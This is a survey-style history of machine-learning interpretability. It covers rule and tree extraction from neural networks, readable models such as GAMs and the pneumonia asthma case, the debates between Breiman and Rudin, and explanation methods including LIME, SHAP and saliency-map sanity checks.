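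The rule sets also became too large to read. Researchers repeatedly found that rules made only with "and" were long and incomprehensible. Every hidden unit also needs its own rules, so a bigger network tends to produce more of them even when the function it has learned is no more complicated. Sometimes the form of the rules causes the problem. Describing the symmetry network's behaviour takes eight rules of six conditions each, one for every symmetrical row, because changing any single input destroys the symmetry. A row of twenty inputs would take 1,024 rules of twenty conditions. The algorithm in the weights is much shorter, but it relies on the two halves cancelling, which rules of this type cannot express.

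Individual hidden units may also have no clear meaning. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activation across many hidden units encodes a property that people would recognise, and each unit helps encode several properties. A rule for one unit may therefore be correct without corresponding to anything in the lender's business. Researchers who later looked for circuits inside networks had the same problem.

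Some researchers changed how networks were trained to make rules easier to extract. One method pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, and another removed as many weights as possible and forced the hidden units into a few discrete states. Craven objects that this avoids the problem, because a network trained under such restrictions may generalise differently from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts better, people still lack an explanation of the model they want to use.

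Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, kept the ordinary network and tested rules that link inputs directly to outputs. His method, validity interval analysis, works with ranges of activation instead of single values. On the two-unit loan network, a simplified version could test the rule "refuse anyone with at least three late payments, a debt share of at least 0.4 and an income of at most 45." For all these applicants, unit A is at least 2 and unit B is at most 1.5, so the score, B − A, is at most −0.5. The rule therefore holds for every applicant it covers, including any not in the data.

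Although this method uses the weights, Zhou classes it as pedagogical because its rules do not include hidden units. The calculation assumes that the hidden units in a layer vary independently, which they usually don't, so the method can fail to confirm true rules. Craven adds that it often produced overly specific rules and had no efficient way to search for good ones.

### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik stopped examining the network's internals. Their algorithm, TREPAN, learns a decision tree from the network's outputs instead of the true labels. In learning theory terms, the network is an oracle, a source that returns the correct label for any case the learner submits. Its outputs are correct by definition because the learner's target is the network's own function.

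TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's classifications. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as they go down the tree. If a training set has roughly 270 patients, for example, only about 17 reach each node after four even splits, which is too few to choose the next split well. TREPAN avoids this shortage by considering at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. If too few training examples reach a node, it generates as many new cases as it needs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, and uses the network to label them.

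It draws each input's value at random from that input's distribution in the training data, so the extra cases somewhat resemble real ones. This ignores correlations between inputs, such as the one between age and blood pressure. A later version in Craven's thesis re-estimates the distributions at lower nodes from the training examples that reach those nodes, which restores some of these correlations.

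TREPAN also differs from ordinary programs in the order in which it grows the tree. At each step it expands the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network currently agree. Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one node, where agreement is 95 per cent, and 10 per cent reach another, where agreement is 60 per cent. Their values are 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands the less visited node first, because more of the tree's disagreements with the network occur there. If the user stops the process early, the tree already contains the splits that promised the largest gains.

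The question at each node can be an m-of-n expression. With three yes-or-no inputs a, b and c, the expression 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true when at least two of the three conditions hold, that is, when

(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c).

Testing every such expression would take too long, so TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either leaving m the same or raising it by one, and accepts changes that separate the classes better. For example, it might change 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c}, which is easier to satisfy, or to 3-of-{a, b, c}, which is harder.

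Two rules determine when the tree stops growing. The first makes a node a leaf when the sample gives enough confidence that nearly all cases there belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik wrote this as prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ, where p is the proportion of cases in the most common class, and set both ε and δ to 0.05. By a formula in Craven's thesis, about 52 cases would be enough at those settings if all had the same answer. The second rule limits the size of the tree, which they set at 15 internal nodes, the points where the tree tests a case. They treated this limit as the user's control over comprehensibility, since a tree that matched the network more closely might be too large to read.

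### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on 303 heart-disease patients, 468 DNA sequences that might contain promoters (sites where a cell starts to read a gene), 20,000 DNA sequences that might code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data. The table gives percentages on test cases, followed by the average tree size. "Symbols" counts every condition inside the questions, so a 2-of-3 expression counts as three.

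| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| C4.5 internal nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| TREPAN internal nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5 symbols | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
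| TREPAN symbols | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's in every case, though the difference for promoters could be due to chance. For heart disease, they recovered most of the network's advantage in accuracy. The m-of-n questions can't fully explain this, because ID2-of-3, another program that used such questions, learned from the original data and reached only 74.6 per cent on heart disease. Learning from the network's labels seems to have worked better than learning from the original data alone, partly because the network could label any number of new cases.

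The evidence on comprehensibility is weaker. Craven and Shavlik called it "problematic to measure" and counted nodes and symbols instead. TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's on all four tasks but more symbols on three of them, and the experiment did not test which count matters more to a reader. A person may well find one 3-of-7 question harder than several plain ones. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as those of conventional programs, but they had not tested whether people could use either kind. When Muggleton and colleagues later tested people on logic programs, one of the shorter programs was the hardest.

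TREPAN uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, regardless of its internal structure. Craven also applied it to groups of networks that vote and to networks that predict exchange rates or control elevators. A tree that imitates another model is now called a surrogate. LIME, a later method, fits a simple surrogate to the cases around a single prediction.

### The limits of fidelity

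Zhou noticed that the field was pursuing both accuracy and fidelity to the network. These aims conflict when the network is wrong about a case, because a rule cannot both copy the network's mistake and correct it. Zhou therefore separated rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims at accurate and readable rules, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims at understanding the network. He proposed dropping fidelity as a criterion for the first and accuracy for the second.

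On the promoter data, the tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, but it disagreed with the network on one sequence in seven. Each sequence either contains a promoter or doesn't, so one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. Given the difference in accuracy, the tree must have been right in about 40 per cent of these cases. That helps a biologist who wants to find promoters, but for someone who wants to know what the network does, those cases are errors like the other disagreements.

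High fidelity on test cases can also conceal which inputs the network uses. For example, a loan network might refuse everyone from one postal district, where every applicant in the data has an income below 30 and almost no one elsewhere does. A tree that refuses people with incomes below 30 would agree with the network on nearly every test case, and a regulator who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the network ignored postal code. TREPAN partly protects against this because it draws each input separately, so it would sometimes generate a high-income applicant from that district, whom the network would refuse and the tree would accept. The more realistic its generated cases become, the fewer such applicants it will produce.

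Perfect fidelity on every possible input would not show that a tree and a network compute in the same way. A tree for the symmetry task could compare the two outermost inputs, stop if they differ, and otherwise go on to the next pair. It would have 21 internal nodes and agree with the network on all 64 input patterns. The network, however, adds up all six weighted inputs at once, and its answer depends on whether the total is zero.

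Damaging the network shows the difference. If someone cuts the connection from the first input to hidden unit A and presents the row 100000, unit A receives nothing from the inputs and unit B receives −14.2, so both stay off and the output wrongly comes on. Anyone who had followed Rumelhart and colleagues' account of the weights could predict this mistake, but the tree, despite its fidelity, provides no basis for predicting it.

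## Models simple enough to read, 1984 to 2019

A tree that TREPAN extracts from a network can make different predictions from the network, and even when their predictions match, the two may rely on different inputs. A lender can avoid both problems by training a short tree directly on past loans and using it to make decisions, because the tree people read is then the model itself. On this definition, a model is interpretable if its form is restricted enough for people to read it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the field. A lender could require, for instance, that an extra late payment never raise a score. Rudin adds that no single restriction suits every field. Unlike Michie's ultra-strong criterion, the definition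 doesn't require testing whether readers learn something.

### Trees, sparse weights and curves

In 1984 Leo Breiman and three other statisticians published CART (classification and regression trees), a method for learning decision trees from data. CART chooses each question by trying the possible thresholds on every input and measuring how mixed the resulting groups are. For a group of borrowers, one common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who repaid. It is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome. Suppose half of 100 borrowers repaid, so their impurity is 0.5. A question about late payments splits them into a group of 40, of whom 10 repaid, and a group of 60, of whom 40 repaid. The groups' impurities are 0.375 and 0.444, and the average weighted by group size is 0.417. CART picks the question with the lowest weighted average, repeats the search inside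 each group, and finally prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size. It does not go back to check whether a different first question would have led to a better tree.

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman recalls showing a large decision tree to a group of Colorado judges. The tree predicted how long criminal cases took, and one of its splits depended on whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. As he left, he overheard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. The judge had read the tree correctly, but the explanation was his own, since the tree showed only that cases in District N took longer.

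Linear models are easy to read when they have few inputs. In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, which fits the weights as usual but caps the sum of their absolute sizes:

minimise the squared errors, subject to |w₁| + |w₂| + ... ≤ t

A tight cap sets some weights to exactly zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.2, weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, −0.3 and 0, and the lender can drop the third input. Statisticians call a model with few non-zero weights sparse.

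A generalized additive model, or GAM, relaxes the linear model in a different way. It replaces each weight with a curve:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Training determines the shape of each curve. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum plus a constant gives the logarithm of the odds, which a standard formula converts to a probability.

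Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitted curves of this kind to the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, to predict who would die. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, then rises, slowly at first, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. Roughly one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a constant of −2.2. With all other terms at zero, a 40-year-old has a total of −2.47, or a 7.8 per cent chance of death, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, or 13.6 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's chance of death to about 30 per cent. A linear model could not express the age curve, because it would have to give the years from 20 to 50 the same effect as those from 56 to 86.

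The curve also jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and the changes in insurance and activity that come with it. They are less sure of the second, since fewer patients were that old and the estimates vary more. When they fitted smoother curves, such details disappeared and accuracy fell, so what a reader sees depends partly on how the modeller fits the curves.

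### Breiman's dilemma

By 2001 Breiman had come to think that readable models gave up too much accuracy. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. His preferred alternative was the random forest, in which a hundred or so trees vote on each case. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and chooses each question from a random selection of inputs. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody could follow how a hundred trees had produced a majority. These are some of his error rates on test cases, in per cent:

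| Data set | Single CART tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and advised choosing the accurate model first and then trying to understand it. His example used 19 variables recorded for 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered this to 17.4 per cent, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised weights in the regression, but a regression with only those two was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

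To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the errors increased. They increased most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better, because they carried nearly the same information. In this case, interpreting the readable model had led to wrong conclusions about the disease, while testing the opaque forest from the outside identified the useful variables. Breiman concluded that the goal was "accurate information" and that interpretability was only one way of getting it.

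He also argued that a single readable model could give a false sense of knowledge. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models often have almost the same error. Removing 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with nearly the same accuracy. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A lender who reads one tree learns how that tree decides, but she might infer different reasons why people default from an equally accurate tree.

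Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the company Fair Isaac, did not recognise the dilemma. Rudin (2025) recounts his reply in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Hoadley had found that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception.

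### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues had a medical reason for pursuing what they called "intelligibility". In the mid-1990s a large project in the United States compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

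Another method learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The data recorded outcomes after treatment, but the hospital needed to know patients' risk without it. If the hospital had relied on a model that followed the pattern, it could have sent asthmatic patients home.

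Nobody had read this rule in the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too, since they had trained on the same kind of data and were more accurate. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, for instance by retraining without that input. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that the rules had not revealed, for example about pregnant women, who might also receive unusually intensive care. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate than the networks. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

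Two decades later Caruana, Lou and their colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a more flexible readable model. They added terms for pairs of inputs to the GAM:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + ...

Each pair of inputs appears as a heat map, a coloured grid with one input along each side. In the map for age and cancer, the added risk for patients with cancer is highest among the youngest and declines with age, while for patients without cancer it rises with age. The method first fits the single curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The 46 inputs formed 1,035 pairs, and the researchers kept ten based on tests on held-out data. The second column of results comes from a larger hospital data set, on which the models predicted which patients would return within 30 days.

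| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data. The model with pairs closed most of that gap.

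The model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the researchers could see the pattern in a graph. Because the model adds its terms together, they could set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without altering the other graphs. They then noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team had missed the chest pain pattern because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. The graph for heart rate had no data between 40 and 120 because someone had recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

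Testing for accuracy would not have caught the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under normal treatment. Reading the model was useful because the readers knew enough medicine to recognise a dangerous pattern, but they would have had more trouble with a false pattern that looked medically reasonable. Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as causes, since retraining with an input added or removed can change the curves for the other inputs.

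The readmission model only loosely fits the definition because it has 4,456 terms, far more than anyone would read through. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms by how much each contributed to an individual patient's score. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor who reads the top terms learns exactly how much each contributed to that prediction, but still doesn't know the whole model. Lipton objected in 2016 that linear models and trees also stop being readable once they are large enough.

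### Whether people can use small models

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested how well people could use four kinds of model whose restricted form is supposed to make them readable. These were decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each; binary trees; ordinary if-then rules; and "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold. Participants solved problems with these formats while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. They did best with tables on all three measures and also voted them the easiest to use. Larger versions lowered accuracy and confidence. A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same function, so a model's readability depends partly on how it is presented.

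Most researchers nevertheless used size as their measure, as Craven and Shavlik did when they counted the nodes in TREPAN's trees. Freitas (2013), in *Comprehensible classification models*, argued that size alone is a poor criterion because it ignores what the conditions mean to the user. Two loan trees may each have five questions, but if one approves people because they have *more* late payments, a loan officer will find it harder to understand and may refuse to use it. Freitas recommended considering monotonicity constraints, which force a prediction to move only in the expected direction as an input rises. The smallest possible tree is easy to read but useless, because it has no questions and gives everyone the same answer.

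Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, gave 69 people a survey of 98 questions about trees. Comprehensibility depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer a question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases reach a leaf near the top, so the researchers proposed measures that weight each leaf's depth by the share of cases that reach it.

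People may also find longer rules more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people who compared learned rules in four subject areas. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones. This is compatible with the findings of Huysmans and colleagues, who measured how well people could apply a model, because the 2018 study measured plausibility, meaning how readily people accepted a rule as an explanation. A rule can be easy to apply but implausible, such as one saying that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days. The preference for longer rules is a reason to be careful with plausibility as a standard, since an extra condition can make a rule more persuasive without making it more accurate.

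### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

By the late 2010s many researchers were building separate explanations for models that nobody could read. Rudin argued that developers should instead use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment. She used "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, people could discard the original and use the explanation. If the explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether it is right in her case.

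An explanation may also use the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend non-linearly on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A linear model could then include race because it helps approximate those non-linear effects. The tree that used income when the loan network used postal code had the same fault. Rudin's argument shows that ProPublica's model could not settle how COMPAS worked, but it does not establish that COMPAS is fair.

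She also objected to COMPAS on practical grounds. It uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly. Rudin compared COMPAS with a list of three if-then rules about age and past offences, one of which predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. The list, which a program called CORELS had learned from data, was as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can check it by hand and see what it omits.

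Rudin called it a myth that accuracy necessarily conflicts with interpretability. She criticised a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. The chart had no units and was not based on data. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Reading the simpler models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved predictions more than changing the method would have.

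Rudin's argument about fidelity is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. It is weaker against narrower ones, such as a letter telling a loan applicant which change would have led to approval. That letter can be exactly true without reproducing the network's other decisions. Interpretable models also face practical obstacles, some of which Rudin acknowledges. A company that sells predictions may lose its business if its model is simple enough for customers to write down and use themselves. Finding the best short rule list can require a very large search, and few developers have the training or software for it.

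### The trade-off in 2025

In her 2025 paper, Rudin uses Breiman's Rashomon effect to argue against his Occam dilemma. She considers the set of all models in a complicated family whose error is within a small margin of the best. If this set is large, it may contain a particular complicated model and every model within some distance of it. If it does, and a simpler family has a member within that distance of every complicated model, then the set must contain at least one simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best.

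Rudin expects many models to perform about equally well where outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models generalise poorly, which leads developers to use simpler families, where many models perform about equally well. She also argues that Breiman underestimated readable models because he judged them by straight-line regressions and CART, which does not search for the best overall tree. Newer programs can find accurate, sparse trees within minutes.

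Breiman's own results fit this account fairly well. The forest barely improved on a single tree for diabetes, where the outcome is hard to predict from the records, but cut errors by almost three quarters for printed letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. The hepatitis data fit less well, because the forest did much better than logistic regression on a noisy medical problem. However, that comparison used only 155 patients and included no optimised tree or additive model.

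A lender working with tables of meaningful inputs therefore has good reason to try a readable model first and to ask for evidence before giving it up. The question remains open, because Rudin is the position's leading advocate and many of the experiments she cites come from her own group. She does not extend the claim to images and language, where she accepts that very complicated networks perform best. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair.

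That explanation works less well for language models. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because many different words can follow the same passage, yet large networks do it far better than any short list of rules. Rudin's argument seems to fail on its other condition, because no known model small enough to read comes close to computing the same function as a large language model.

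## Explanations of single predictions and the tests of them, 2013 to 2020

Rudin's exception for images covers the field where deep networks first clearly outperformed other methods. On the 2012 ImageNet benchmark for classifying photographs, the best entry, a deep network, had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports these figures and states that researchers still had "little insight into the internal operation" of such networks.

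Nobody could read a network with millions of parameters, so researchers began to ask why it gave a particular output for a particular picture. An answer has to hold for only that one input, so it can be short even if the model is enormous. One simple method is to cover part of a photograph and see whether the score for "dog" falls. An explanation that scores each part of the input for its influence on the output is called an attribution.

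### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score of a class. In a linear model the sizes of the weights would give this ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one picture I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is a derivative, the rate at which the class score S changes as one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, normally used to adjust a network's weights, can compute all these derivatives in a single pass. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. On this definition, an explanation lists how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

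The two-unit loan network shows that such a list describes only the effects of tiny changes to one applicant's inputs. For the applicant with an income of 40, a debt share of 0.5 and two late payments, both units are on, and the derivatives are 0.1 for income, −5 for debt share and −1 for late payments. For someone with a debt share of 0.1 and two late payments, unit A is off, so the derivative for late payments is zero, even though a third late payment would turn the unit on and lower the score.

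To show that the maps were useful, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects. They got 46.4 per cent of test pictures wrong, which was good for a network trained only on class labels. That year's competition winner, trained on pictures with the locations marked, got 29.9 per cent wrong. But a map scored well on this test if it marked the object, whether or not the network relied on the object. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the photographer's tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures would have scored badly.

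### LIME

A single pixel means little to a reader, and some models, such as random forests, have no useful derivatives because their output changes in jumps. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that worked on any model and used parts of the input that people recognise. They defined explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a "qualitative understanding" of how those parts relate to the prediction. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input x:

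ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complicated model and G is a family of simple ones, such as linear models or short trees. L measures how badly the simple model g approximates f, and π_x gives more weight to errors on cases close to x. Ω measures the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree. LIME's explanation is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω. TREPAN had made a similar compromise between fidelity and size, but for the whole model.

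For a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random selections of words deleted and records the model's output for each. It weights every copy by

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance from the original text and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then uses the lasso to select at most K words and fits a weight to each. In this version Ω is zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

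In one experiment, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A version of the classifier trained without many such words scored lower on other newsgroup posts, at 88.6 per cent, but scored 69.0 per cent on a new collection of religious web pages, where the original scored 57.3. People with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and tended to choose the one that did better on the web pages, although the other had higher test accuracy. They also chose well using a cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME.

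In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, so the second look may have caused some of the change.

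These experiments tested whether explanations help people. To test whether explanations were true of the model, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90 per cent of them. They acknowledged that LIME could fail in other cases. Greying out patches of a photograph will not reveal that a model recognises "retro" images by their sepia tint, and no linear explanation will fit a model that is strongly curved even close to the input x. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

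### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weighting π_x had been chosen by rule of thumb. One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A sickness score is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. A patient with both symptoms wants to know how much each contributed to her score.

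LIME would fit a linear model to the four possible combinations. If all four count equally, the best fit is

score = 2 + 1 × fever + 1 × cough

which gives this patient a 4, not a 2. If the weight halves with each missing symptom, the best fit is roughly

score = 3.56 − 0.33 × fever − 0.33 × cough

Each symptom now lowers the score, because the combinations with one symptom removed, where the score jumps to 5, get more weight than the combination with no symptoms. LIME's definition gives no basis for choosing between the two answers.

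Lundberg and Lee proposed three requirements. The attributions, added to a base value, must equal the model's output exactly (local accuracy). An input that is absent gets zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall (consistency). They proved that only one set of attributions satisfies all three, the Shapley values that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. For M inputs, the value of input i is

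φᵢ = Σ |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. This is the average amount that input i adds when the inputs join in every possible order. With two symptoms there are two orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The base value is 0, and the two inputs' values add up to the patient's score of 2. Lundberg and Lee called the method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It explains an output by dividing the difference between that output and a base value fairly among the inputs. The values do not show what would happen if an input changed. The fever's value is +1, but without the fever this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5.

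They also found the weighting under which LIME returns Shapley values. It puts infinite weight on the complete input and on the empty one, so the linear model has to match the original model's output on both. Calculating the values exactly requires every combination of input features, so software usually samples combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

A loan model cannot run without a value for income, so SHAP replaces f(S) with the average output over cases that share the known inputs. The three requirements do not determine whether this average should account for links between inputs. In the earlier example, the network refuses everyone from one postal district, where all incomes are low. Suppose it ignores income, half of all applicants live in the district, and nobody elsewhere has a low income. An applicant from the district has a refusal probability of 1, against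 an average of 0.5, and the difference of 0.5 is divided between her district and her income. If the software accounts for the link between the inputs, knowing her income is as informative as knowing her district, so each gets 0.25. If it treats the inputs as independent, the district gets 0.5 and income gets zero. Both results are Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the uniqueness proof assumes somebody has already chosen how to value each set of inputs.

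Lundberg and Lee also checked SHAP against human judgement. They asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the symptoms. They asked 52 people to divide five dollars among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz, where the amount earned depended only on the highest score. The Shapley values for the men are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. SHAP agreed with the most common answers much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The participants were judging what a fair division looks like in a model they fully understood, so the result supports Shapley values as a way to share credit. It is weaker evidence that people will draw correct conclusions from SHAP about a model they don't understand.

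### Saliency maps for a broken network

By 2018 there were many ways to draw saliency maps, and researchers often preferred the methods whose maps looked best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that do not depend on looks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than chance on new pictures. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change greatly in both cases.

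When the network's weights were randomized, the plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues changed, and so did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

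Two other methods gave mixed results. "Gradient times input" multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a blank picture to the real one before multiplying. With random weights, the signs of the values in these maps became unrelated to the originals almost at once. But the bird in the test photograph was still visible, because both methods multiply by the picture, which makes it show up in the map.

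Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of a standard edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. The output looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation. In a picture of a bird, an edge detector marks the bird's outline. People expect the bird to matter, so they accept the outline as an explanation of why the network answered "bird".

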